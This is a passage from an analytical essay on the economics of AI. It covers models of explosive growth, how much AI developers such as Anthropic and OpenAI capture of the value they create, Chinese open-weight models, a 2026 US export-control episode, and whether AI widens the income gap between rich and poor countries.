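A more fundamental reason is that production depends on many tasks that cannot replace one another. If AI designs a house in seconds, people still have to wait for somebody to build it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow tasks "weak links" and calculate how much they matter. Suppose AI performs some tasks infinitely well, and those tasks now account for a share s of the economy. Then output grows by a factor of

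(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Intellectual tasks that people could do remotely account for roughly a third of the American economy. With σ = 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinite productivity in all of them would raise output by just under a fifth. With σ = 0.5 the gain is 50 per cent, and with σ = 0.75 output more than triples.

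Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which AI helps produce new ideas and so speeds up further automation. If automation continues at its historical pace across the economy, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

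The calculations depend heavily on how fast companies automated tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti measured this by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic". Their main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Other economists see the weak links elsewhere. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) points to care, construction and hospitality, and argues that doubling productivity in a fifth of the economy would add only 20 per cent to output. That is a fair estimate for AI without robots, but Davidson assumes robots that can do the other work too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even with robots, people would still have to check what AI does. Even if checking were only 1 per cent of the work, it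 could hold back the other 99 per cent.

### The case for it

Those who expect explosive growth reply that the weak links will not last. In a review of growth theory, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek conclude that if machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines, growth would rise dramatically even without automated research. Research by AI would speed this up, but might not be enough by itself to cause such a rise.

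*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest recent paper on this side. It models an economy in which discoveries in one field help researchers in others, so that better software leads to better chips and vice versa. Higher output also pays for more research. As in the research loop, growth becomes explosive if these effects outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other fields.

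Davidson and colleagues include bottlenecks and find that growth still explodes if automation spreads fast enough. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth once machines do every task. The two papers agree that full automation could produce explosive growth and that slow tasks can delay it, but they disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Neither can settle that with data from an economy in which people still do most of those tasks.

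Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers an acceleration distinctly possible but expects weak links to slow it. He notes that an ordinary desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. They still consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable expectation.

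People in AI companies often predict much faster growth. Dario Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 per cent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner 30 per cent or more. Anthropic's economic model produces 15 per cent only in its extreme scenario, which the company does not present as a prediction, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups still disagree widely, even when they have an incentive to agree, because they start from different assumptions about how the world changes.

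Economists may be moving towards the technologists' view. HeadTopics' *Economistas revisan proyecciones de crecimiento por inteligencia artificial* describes a 2026 conference at Brown University where scepticism had fallen sharply within months. It reports that most economists who study the subject systematically now consider very fast growth a viable scenario. This is a second-hand account of one meeting, and considering a scenario viable is much weaker than expecting it.

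### How much growth a runaway lead requires

Davidson's example of a country 14 years ahead shows why these forecasts matter. The table gives the size of the leader's economy relative to the follower's after both have grown at a new rate for at least 14 years, assuming the follower copies nothing.

| Yearly growth | Leader's output divided by follower's | Leader's share of their combined output |
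|---|---|---|
| 3% (Davidson's starting point) | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5% (top of Moll and Imas's range) | 2.0 | 66% |
| 15% (Anthropic's extreme scenario) | 7.1 | 88% |
| 30% (explosive growth) | 39 | 98% |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 128 | 99% |

Growth of 5 per cent a year would be faster than the United States has sustained for any long period in living memory, but the leader's economy would still be only twice the size of the follower's. The leader would come to produce nearly all output only if explosive growth lasted for more than a decade.

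Acceleration may also favour a country that is not ahead in AI models. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could keep AI progress accelerating on its own: about 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. Producing more chips, the most likely of the three, depends on factories, and Davidson thinks China could produce more than half of world output if superintelligence required a huge industrial expansion.

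## Which countries earn the money from AI

The last premise of the winner-takes-all argument is that the country with the best AI keeps the gains. Producers such as Anthropic and OpenAI hope to profit from their models. Suppliers earn money by selling these companies chips, electricity and space in data centres. Users gain whenever AI saves them more than it costs. When a Brazilian bank pays an American company for AI that runs on chips from Taiwan, all three countries gain something, although only one has a frontier model.

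### How much innovators usually keep

Value capture is the share of a technology's total benefit that its producers keep as income. The economist William Nordhaus estimated it in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), using data on productivity and profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He counted only profits above the normal return on capital. By this measure, innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of their innovations' value to society, and most of the rest went to customers through lower prices.

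Two estimates lie behind this figure. Innovators kept about 7 per cent of the benefit at first, and that share shrank by about a fifth each year as competitors copied them. If an innovation brings society the same benefit every year for ever, then

value capture = a · ρ / (ρ + δ)

where a is the innovator's initial share, δ is the yearly rate at which it shrinks, and ρ is the discount rate, which makes later benefits count for less. With a = 0.07, δ = 0.2 and a discount rate of 9 per cent, the result is 2.2 per cent.

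An AI company could start with a far larger share of the benefit from a new model and still capture little of the total. Suppose it keeps half the benefit at first, but its share halves every seven months, which is roughly how far Chinese developers have trailed on average. Then δ is 1.19, and the company captures 3.5 per cent of the total benefit. If its share shrank by only 5 per cent a year, it would capture 32 per cent.

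Nordhaus's figure is an average for a whole economy, so some companies kept much more. During the internet boom, investors also expected innovators to keep far more than the average. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Nordhaus's work, reports that innovators would have had to keep about 90 per cent of the benefits to justify the $6 trillion rise in the value of "new economy" companies between 1995 and 2000. Share prices collapsed soon afterwards.

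The same calculation can be done for Anthropic, which is seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion. If the company captured 2.2 per cent of the value it created, its products would have to be worth about $90 trillion to society in present value, nearly a year of world output. Investors who accept that valuation must expect AI to be extraordinarily useful, or expect Anthropic to keep a much larger share of the value than innovators usually do.

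### Why AI companies might keep more

Few companies can afford to train frontier models, but running a finished model is cheap compared with what customers pay. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and received $16.3 billion in revenue. That left 85 cents of every dollar of revenue, or 66 cents after marketing and fees to sales partners. Most of the company's compute went to training, research and internal use. A newcomer would have to spend billions on such work before its first sale.

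These high fixed costs limit the number of sellers but do not prevent a price war. Once several companies have trained good models, each would rather sell cheaply than lose a customer, because any price above the cost of running the model helps pay for research it has already done.

AI can also replace workers, which raises the maximum price a seller could charge. This makes a monopoly more valuable but does not create one. Suppose a bookkeeper costs €40,000 a year and an AI that does the same work costs €1,000 to run. A foreign company with no competitors could charge almost €40,000 and would receive money that used to go to a local employee. Competition between two equally good sellers would push the price down towards €1,000.

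### The accounts of producers and suppliers

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term compute contracts. Its costs also included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

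OpenAI was much further from making a profit. It had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

Nvidia earned far more than either. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives its latest quarterly revenue as $115.8 billion and its net income as $65.3 billion. Its profit for the quarter was 56% of its revenue and almost four times Anthropic's revenue.

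Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute, equipment leases and data centres. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) lists the largest recipients as Broadcom with about $161 billion, Google with $121 billion, SpaceX with up to $120.5 billion and Amazon with $110 billion. About $70 billion is due within a year, roughly what Anthropic would take in annually at its third-quarter pace.

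Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. In 2025 they kept about 16 cents of every dollar of these sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Their share seems to have risen since. Sales through the cloud companies made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Fees to sales partners, which include some other companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. That increase alone equals about a third of the cloud sales.

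These suppliers and resellers are nearly all American, so the United States earns a great deal from AI even though its model developers struggle to make a profit. But much of that income comes from chips and cloud services, which customers would still need if they switched to another country's models.

### Suppliers, hosts and investors abroad

American chip companies depend on foreign suppliers such as TSMC and ASML. SK Hynix in South Korea supplies much of the memory for Nvidia's chips, and Tokyo Electron in Japan builds machines for chip factories. The companies' accounts for 2024 (for Tokyo Electron, the year to March 2025) show that this work can be profitable.

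| Country | Company | Sales, billions of dollars | Net profit as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC | 90 | 41% |
| South Korea | SK Hynix | 49 | 30% |
| Netherlands | ASML | 31 | 27% |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron | 16 | 22% |

The figures include chips and machines for phones, cars and ordinary computers, so only part of this income came from AI. They also predate the huge growth in AI spending in 2025 and 2026. All four companies made large profits in countries that have no leading AI model.

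Their position gives these countries bargaining power as well as income. In *AI's Economic Winners*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Patterson (2026) expects some countries to keep this power because they dominate an essential input, even if AI does not make their whole economies much richer. China also has bargaining power, because Nvidia relies on Chinese critical minerals. Anthropic warns investors that most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, where tension with China could interrupt production, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

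The Gulf states host AI data centres and invest in AI. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a data-centre campus whose tenants will include OpenAI. A host country earns rent and sells electricity, but it imports the chips, which are the most expensive part of an AI data centre.

Owning shares in AI companies may pay better. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, which valued the company at $183 billion. At the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic now wants, shares bought in that round would be worth up to 11 times as much, depending on how much new share issues diluted them. A country can therefore profit from American models without the talent or chips to train its own.

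### Foreign customers and taxes

The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, Reuters reports, so a little over a third of its $4.6 billion in revenue came from abroad. But nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude took place outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025).

Much of this difference may arise because businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue, do not count as consumers. Subscriptions brought in $789 million in 2025, while usage-based payments brought in $3.8 billion. Even so, many people abroad benefit from Claude while paying Anthropic little or nothing.

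Most tax treaties allow a country to tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a permanent base there, such as an office. A country with many Claude users but no Anthropic office will therefore usually collect no corporate tax from Anthropic, though it can charge value-added tax on the sales. Anthropic and OpenAI have little profit to tax for now, but governments can already tax profitable suppliers such as Nvidia and TSMC.

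### Prices and competition

AI companies usually charge business customers by the token. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* compares DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which cost $0.28 per million output tokens in the summer of 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which cost $25, about 89 times as much. But V4 Flash is a light model and Opus 4.8 was one of Anthropic's strongest, so the two are not equally good at difficult work.

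Staff at OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models, said Chinese open-weight models typically cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI. The flagship models would thus cost 2.5 to 10 times as much per token. The difference per finished job may be smaller, since a weaker model may need more tokens or several attempts.

Many American customers have decided that the cheaper Chinese models are good enough. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites Bloomberg's estimate that Chinese models account for roughly 60 per cent of American companies' use of OpenRouter. Another estimate puts the share at 63 per cent in early July, up from less than 10 per cent a year earlier. OpenRouter attracts many independent developers and start-ups with little money, so the Chinese share is probably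 lower among large companies.

Chinese models' low prices make their share of spending much smaller than their share of tokens. If they handle 60 per cent of tokens at a fifth of the American price, they receive only 23 per cent of the money. This helps explain why Chinese developers earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, even though their models are so popular.

Cheaper rivals probably push down the prices American AI companies charge. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and discounts for customers reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports. The company says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, partly because it is more efficient. It also says it kept its profit margins, so customers gained at little expense to the company. Part of the saving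 would have been possible without competition, but a monopolist would have had less reason to pass it on.

### American firms on Chinese models

After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) concluded in a report of 20 November that American companies use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. The committees also found that no American developer offers an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance.

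Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The savings go to American companies and perhaps their customers, and the money spent on computing goes to whoever runs the servers.

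Alibaba has therefore created value for Airbnb without directly capturing any of it. The committees call this a deliberate strategy. State funds and cheap compute help Chinese developers survive heavy losses while other countries come to depend on their models. The developers can start charging later. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

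The committees compare the danger of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to help American carriers replace. They warn that removing the models could also take years and cost billions, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

Higher prices are less of a threat once a company has downloaded a model, because the developer cannot take the parameters back. Airbnb could keep using its present versions at least until they became outdated. Replacing a downloaded model is possible but may sometimes be slow. DoorDash estimates that it would take six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. The company behind the programming tool Cursor, which built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk,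 according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report vague about specific security risks and thinks the larger danger is that American companies will fail to compete. Uren therefore welcomes the committees' proposal for a national programme to develop American open-weight models. If the programme worked, it would lower prices further and leave producers in both countries with a smaller share of the benefits.

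China may also gain from AI models that it gives away. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models let Chinese factories, warehouses and robot makers adopt AI cheaply. Their work then produces data that can improve later models and robots. On this account, China would earn its money from manufactured goods, helped by cheap AI.

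### A firm that pays 1 and saves 5

Suppose a transport company in a country with no AI industry buys American AI services for €1 million a year and saves €5 million, so it is €4 million better off. If the seller's costs resemble Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, €150,000 of the payment covers running the models and €190,000 covers marketing and partners' fees, leaving €660,000 for research and profit.

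If a Chinese open-weight model can do the job equally well for €0.2 million, the American seller has to match that price or lose the customer. The transport company then keeps €4.8 million. Its competitors can buy the same AI, so they will probably all cut their prices, and most of the gain will pass to the people and businesses whose goods they carry.

A monopolist that knew how much the company saved could charge €4.5 million and leave the company €0.5 million. But sellers rarely know this, and a price that high would drive away customers who save less.

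| Situation | Price of the AI | Company's yearly gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Competition | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Monopoly | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| American AI cut off, no substitute | none | 0 | 0 |
| American AI cut off, weaker open-weight substitute | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.2, or nothing if the company runs a free model itself |

*Amounts in millions of euros.*

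The last row is for a weaker model assumed to save only €4 million. Such a model limits what the American company can charge even when nobody has cut off access. A leader can charge for its advantage over the next best model, but not for the whole benefit of AI. A customer who can gain €3.8 million from the weaker model will pay at most €1.2 million for one that saves €5 million.

For the country as a whole, it matters what the company saves. If it saves imported fuel, the country gains as much as the company does. If it saves wages, the dismissed workers lose €5 million until they find other jobs. Suppose they go on to produce a fraction f of what they produced before. With an AI price of P million euros, the country's gain is

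5f − P

If the AI costs €1 million, the customer's country is better off if the replaced workers recover at least 20 per cent of their former output. That threshold is only 4 per cent under competition but 90 per cent under monopoly. A monopoly on AI that replaces workers could therefore make the customer's country poorer even though the customer gains.

### When the supplier's government cuts off access

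On 12 June 2026 the American Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

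The department gave no reason in its letter, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic believed officials were reacting to a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and called the order disproportionate. On 26 June the government allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 at the end of the month, about two and a half weeks after the order.

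The interruption was short, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. A longer interruption would hurt a company like the one in the example much more if it had already dismissed the staff who used to do the work. If switching to an open-weight model took six months, the company would lose about €2 million in savings, plus the cost of hiring people in the meantime. The American seller would also lose revenue.

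The power to cut off access is an advantage of leading in AI, but a government weakens that power by using it. Foreign companies that fear another order cutting them off have a reason to keep an open-weight model ready, even if it is slightly worse. Having a backup makes the next threat less frightening and limits what American companies can charge.

### What the best model secures

The best model can attract investors, highly paid researchers, and customers who need it for difficult work. It also increases demand for chips and cloud services, which bring the United States more profit today than the models do. The United States could keep much of that income without leading in models. For example, when Airbnb runs the Chinese model Qwen on American servers, an American company can still earn money from the computing. Leading in models would be worth less to the United States if customers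 ran American models on foreign chips.

Patterson argues that the United States and China will not necessarily gain the most from AI, even though they lead in frontier models. A country's gains will also depend on its labour market, its public finances and how ready people are to use the technology. In *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, a podcast with the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby, Patterson says it is too early to call the United States the economic winner and admits that nobody knows which country will win.

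As of 2026, competition has kept prices low enough for users in many countries to benefit, while the leading developers have barely made money or have lost billions. This could change if one company gained a lasting monopoly on AI that did most people's work, but a lead of several months over cheap open-weight models doesn't give a company that kind of power over its customers.

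## Whether AI widens the gap between rich and poor countries

A country with no AI industry can gain a great deal from cheap AI and still fall further behind if richer countries gain more. Economists say that incomes converge when they grow by a larger percentage in poor countries than in rich ones, and diverge when the opposite happens. Suppose people earn $60,000 a year in one country and $3,000 in another, and incomes grow by 1 per cent in the first and 5 per cent in the second. The first country goes from being 20 times as rich as the second to 19.2 times, so their incomes are converging, even though the gap in dollars has grown by $450.

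AI could slow poor countries' convergence with rich ones without reversing it. It could also widen the income gap in dollars even if the relative gap does not grow. People who warn of a new "great divergence" do not always make clear which of these outcomes they expect.

### The first great divergence

Until about 1800 most economies grew very slowly. Britain industrialised first, and Belgium, France, the United States and Germany followed within decades. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) compares 17 "Western" countries with the rest of the world. Average income in the Western group was 1.9 times as high as elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times as high in 2000, so the ratio grew by an average of about 0.7 per cent a year.

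Britain lost its own lead much sooner. The United States overtook it in income per person around 1900, and German companies overtook British ones in chemicals and steel. A group of countries pulled away from the rest of the world, while the leader within the group changed.

Some countries joined the group later. From 1868 Japan's government hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad, and low wages let Japanese mills sell cotton goods cheaply. South Korea and Taiwan took a similar route after 1960, and China after 1978. They exported goods that needed many low-paid workers, bought better machines with the earnings, and moved on to more difficult products. Economists call this catch-up growth, in which a poorer economy grows quickly by adopting technology that others have invented.

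Comin and Mestieri's Western group includes Japan, which was much poorer than Britain in 1820 but later caught up. Counting Japan among the rich countries makes the rest of the world's record of catching up look worse than it was. Even so, most of the world did not catch up in the 180 years after 1820.

### Early arrival, light use

Comin and Mestieri studied how 25 major technologies spread through 139 countries. A technology tends to spread along a similar curve everywhere, but the curve starts later in countries where the technology took longer to arrive, and stays lower in countries that use less of it for the size of their economy. The average technology took 42 years to arrive, and non-Western countries used it about half as intensively as Western ones.

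Over two centuries, the delay before new technologies reached poor countries became much shorter. Spinning machines and steamships reached them long after they reached the West, whereas mobile phones and the internet arrived within a few years almost everywhere (Comin 2016). But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use a technology is wider for recent technologies than for old ones. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the two trends together would have multiplied the income gap by 2.9, compared with an actual factor of 3.9. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

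They do not try to explain why use diverged, but they mention several things that can hold it back. For example, lorries are less useful where roads are bad, companies that cannot borrow cannot buy machines, and powerful groups may block a technology that threatens their business.

A student in Lagos can use a new chatbot on the same day as a student in London. But if AI follows the pattern of twentieth-century technologies, this early access will be a poor predictor of how much Nigerian companies produce with AI.

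### The IMF's estimate

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has published the best-known estimate of how AI will affect countries at different levels of income. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, assume that a country's gain depends on three things:

- Exposure is the share of workers whose jobs involve many tasks that AI can do. It is about 60 per cent in advanced economies, 42 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries.
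- Preparedness is a score between 0 and 1 for digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77 and Nigeria 0.34.
- Access is 1 if a country can get the chips, data and software it needs, and lower if it cannot.

They take an estimate of how much AI will raise productivity in one country, the benchmark, and scale it for the others:

productivity gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) / (benchmark's preparedness × exposure) × access

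In sectors that sell mostly at home, such as shops, schools, hospitals and building firms, exposure to AI is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries. Preparedness is 0.77 in the United States and averages 0.35 in low-income countries. With full access, productivity in these sectors rises in low-income countries by (0.35 × 0.47) / (0.77 × 0.67), or 32 per cent, of the American gain. Most of the difference comes from preparedness. In farming, mining and most manufacturing, the gain in low-income countries is only 18 per cent of the American one.

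Cerutti and colleagues then use a model of the world economy to estimate how investment, trade and exchange rates respond to these gains. The table shows how much higher output is after ten years than it would have been without AI.

| Region | Preparedness | Output gain, high case | Output gain, low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
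| European Union and Switzerland | 0.68 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 0.64 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets in Asia, with Russia | 0.50 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 0.35 | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The United States gains twice as much as the low-income countries, but that group contains only eight countries, including Nigeria, Bangladesh and Senegal. Many of the poorest countries, such as Mali and Ethiopia, are in the last row of the table.

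Even in the high case, the extra divergence is small. If output rises over ten years by 5.4 per cent in one country and 2.7 per cent in another, the ratio between them grows by 2.6 per cent. At the average pace since 1820, the ratio would grow by almost 8 per cent in the same time. A poor country whose income would otherwise catch up by half a percentage point a year would still catch up, but about half as fast.

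These results depend heavily on the scaling formula, under which a country with twice the preparedness score gains twice as much. The score is an average of many indicators and has no natural unit, so benefits may not rise in proportion to it. The model also leaves out unemployment and foreign ownership of companies, so it cannot show what happens if AI puts many people in a poor country out of work or if the profits go abroad.

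The model measures exposure to AI by people's jobs, so it may underestimate gains in places where AI mostly improves machines. Cerutti and colleagues mention this limitation for Chinese factories. Even in the high case, AI in the model raises American productivity by only 4.3 per cent over ten years, so the results have little bearing on AGI.

### Robots go where wages are high

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) finds a much larger effect using a simpler model. A later version appeared in an economics journal in 2022. The model has one rich country and one poor country, and the rich one produces 15 times as much per person. Both use workers, ordinary capital and "robots", which include AI software as well as machines. In the scenario studied, robots become twice as productive in both countries.

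Companies in the rich country already use more robots, because robots save them more in wages. In the model,

ratio of robots per worker = (ratio of wages)^σ

where σ measures how easily robots replace workers. Suppose wages are ten times as high in the rich country. With σ = 1 it uses ten times as many robots per worker, and robots earn the same share of income in both countries. Better robots then raise output by the same percentage in both. With σ = 3 the rich country uses a thousand times as many robots per worker, so it gains far more when they improve. Its output eventually rises by 39 per cent, and the poor country's by much less.

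The poor country can also lose output for a time. Robots are now such a good investment in the rich country that savers in the poor one send their money there, and the poor country's own companies invest less. Those savers later receive income from the robots they helped pay for, so the country eventually consumes more than it produces. If its government keeps the money at home, the country avoids most of the fall in output but gives up nearly all of this income. In a real country, the benefit would go mainly to people rich enough to invest abroad.

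The third effect can make the poor country permanently poorer. In an extended version of the model, robots replace unskilled workers and help skilled ones. The poor country specialises in goods that need a lot of unskilled work, such as clothes, and robots make these goods cheaper everywhere. The country then earns less for its exports, and when σ is high, this loss outweighs the gains from its own robots.

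The main result holds only if σ is above 1. Across 43 countries in 2010, a 1 per cent higher wage in manufacturing was associated with about 1.65 per cent more industrial robots per worker, and other research on computers and software suggests values of σ between 2 and 3.3. These figures support the assumption, though wages and robot use might both be high for a third reason, such as good engineering schools. But middle-income countries raised their share of the world's industrial robots from about 5 per cent in 2010 to almost 24 per cent in 2016. China installed most of these robots although its wages were far below American ones, so low wages do not always prevent the use of robots.

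The assumption about skill fits less well in 2026, when AI systems write software and do research tasks, while robots that can sew a shirt or repair a roof are much less advanced. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if robots replaced skilled workers instead, the third effect would reverse, and the poor country's exports would become more valuable relative to the skilled services it buys.

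This model contains no AGI either. Robots improve once and then stop improving, people remain necessary, and no machine does research.

### The White House's version

In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, compared AI with the industrial revolution in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The paper considers whether AI will cause a second great divergence and collects estimates of AI's effect on output. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7 per cent for the world, and a paper from the Bank for International Settlements gives 20 to 45 per cent for the United States.

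The last row of the Council's table, for machines that can do all human work (AGI), gives growth of "≥45%". This figure, from the economist Robin Hanson, is for a single year, while the other rows give total gains over several years. Growth of 45 per cent a year would make an economy 41 times as large after ten years, whereas a total gain of 45 per cent over ten years is less than 4 per cent a year. The Council explains this difference in a note and leaves AGI out of the rest of its analysis.

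The Council also thinks recent investment seems to rule out the lowest estimates, because spending on AI raised American output at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025. But Acemoglu estimated how much more productive AI will make the economy, not how much spending on it adds to output. Building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not anybody later finds a good use for it.

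To answer its own question, the Council relies on comparisons of investment, models and use, in which the United States usually comes first, China second and the European Union third. It does not estimate how incomes in poor countries will change, but it cites Alonso and colleagues, in whose model the United States gains 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. The 19.5 per cent gain comes from the case in which AI replaces unskilled workers and poor countries fall behind.

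The Council has an interest in the answer. It devotes a chapter of its report, "The Trump Revolution", to the president's policies and ends the report by praising them. It also uses some of its evidence to promote them. For example, it reports that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown more than twice as fast as the G7 group of rich countries since late 2022. But the partnership dates from December 2025, so it cannot have caused that growth.

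According to the report, many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones for the past 25 years. Anyone predicting that AI will greatly widen the gap between rich and poor countries has to explain why its effect would be strong enough to reverse this trend.

### Who uses AI now

AI use is spread much more evenly across countries than the chips that run it. The United States has over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute but accounted for only 19 per cent of visits to ChatGPT in November 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. Israel and Singapore used Claude the most per person.

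World Bank researchers cited by the Council found that middle-income countries accounted for half of generative AI use in 2024 and low-income countries for less than 1 per cent. About 9 per cent of the world's people live in low-income countries and about 17 per cent in high-income ones. The average person in a high-income country therefore used generative AI roughly four times as much as one in a middle-income country, and more than 25 times as much as one in a low-income country.

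Obstacles to using AI in poor countries include a lack of electricity, poor internet connections, a lack of digital skills, and AI that works badly in local languages. A shortage of local data centres is less of an obstacle for ordinary users, since a company in Nairobi can send its requests to a data centre in Europe. But the company has to pay in foreign currency, and its work stops when the connection fails.

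Visits to a chatbot are also a better measure of whether people use AI than of how intensively they use it. A teenager asking for help with homework and a bank checking loan applications may both count as users. In the United States in 2025, about 40 per cent of workers used generative AI at work and 45 per cent of businesses in one company's data paid for an AI subscription, but only about 10 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The choice among such measures can change a ranking of countries a good deal.

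Poor countries have sometimes skipped a stage that rich ones went through. Many built mobile networks without connecting most homes to a landline. Cerutti and colleagues give the example of M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that lets people send, save and borrow money by phone without a bank account. It spread quickly because few Kenyans had anything better. An AI that gives medical advice might likewise be more valuable in a village without a doctor than in a city with good hospitals. But M-Pesa needed only simple phones and a network of local agents, while a factory full of robots needs reliable power, spare parts and engineers.

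### Call centres and programmers

India and the Philippines followed a newer route to catch-up growth by selling services to rich countries, mainly programming from India and call-centre work from the Philippines. AI is already good at both, so these countries may be the first to find out whether it stops poor countries from using low wages to compete for work.

Low wages protect such jobs for a while. Suppose a call-centre worker costs $42,000 a year in the United States and $7,000 in the Philippines. As AI gets cheaper, it undercuts the American first. The time until it also undercuts the Filipino is

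delay = ln(ratio of wages) / ln(yearly fall in the cost of AI)

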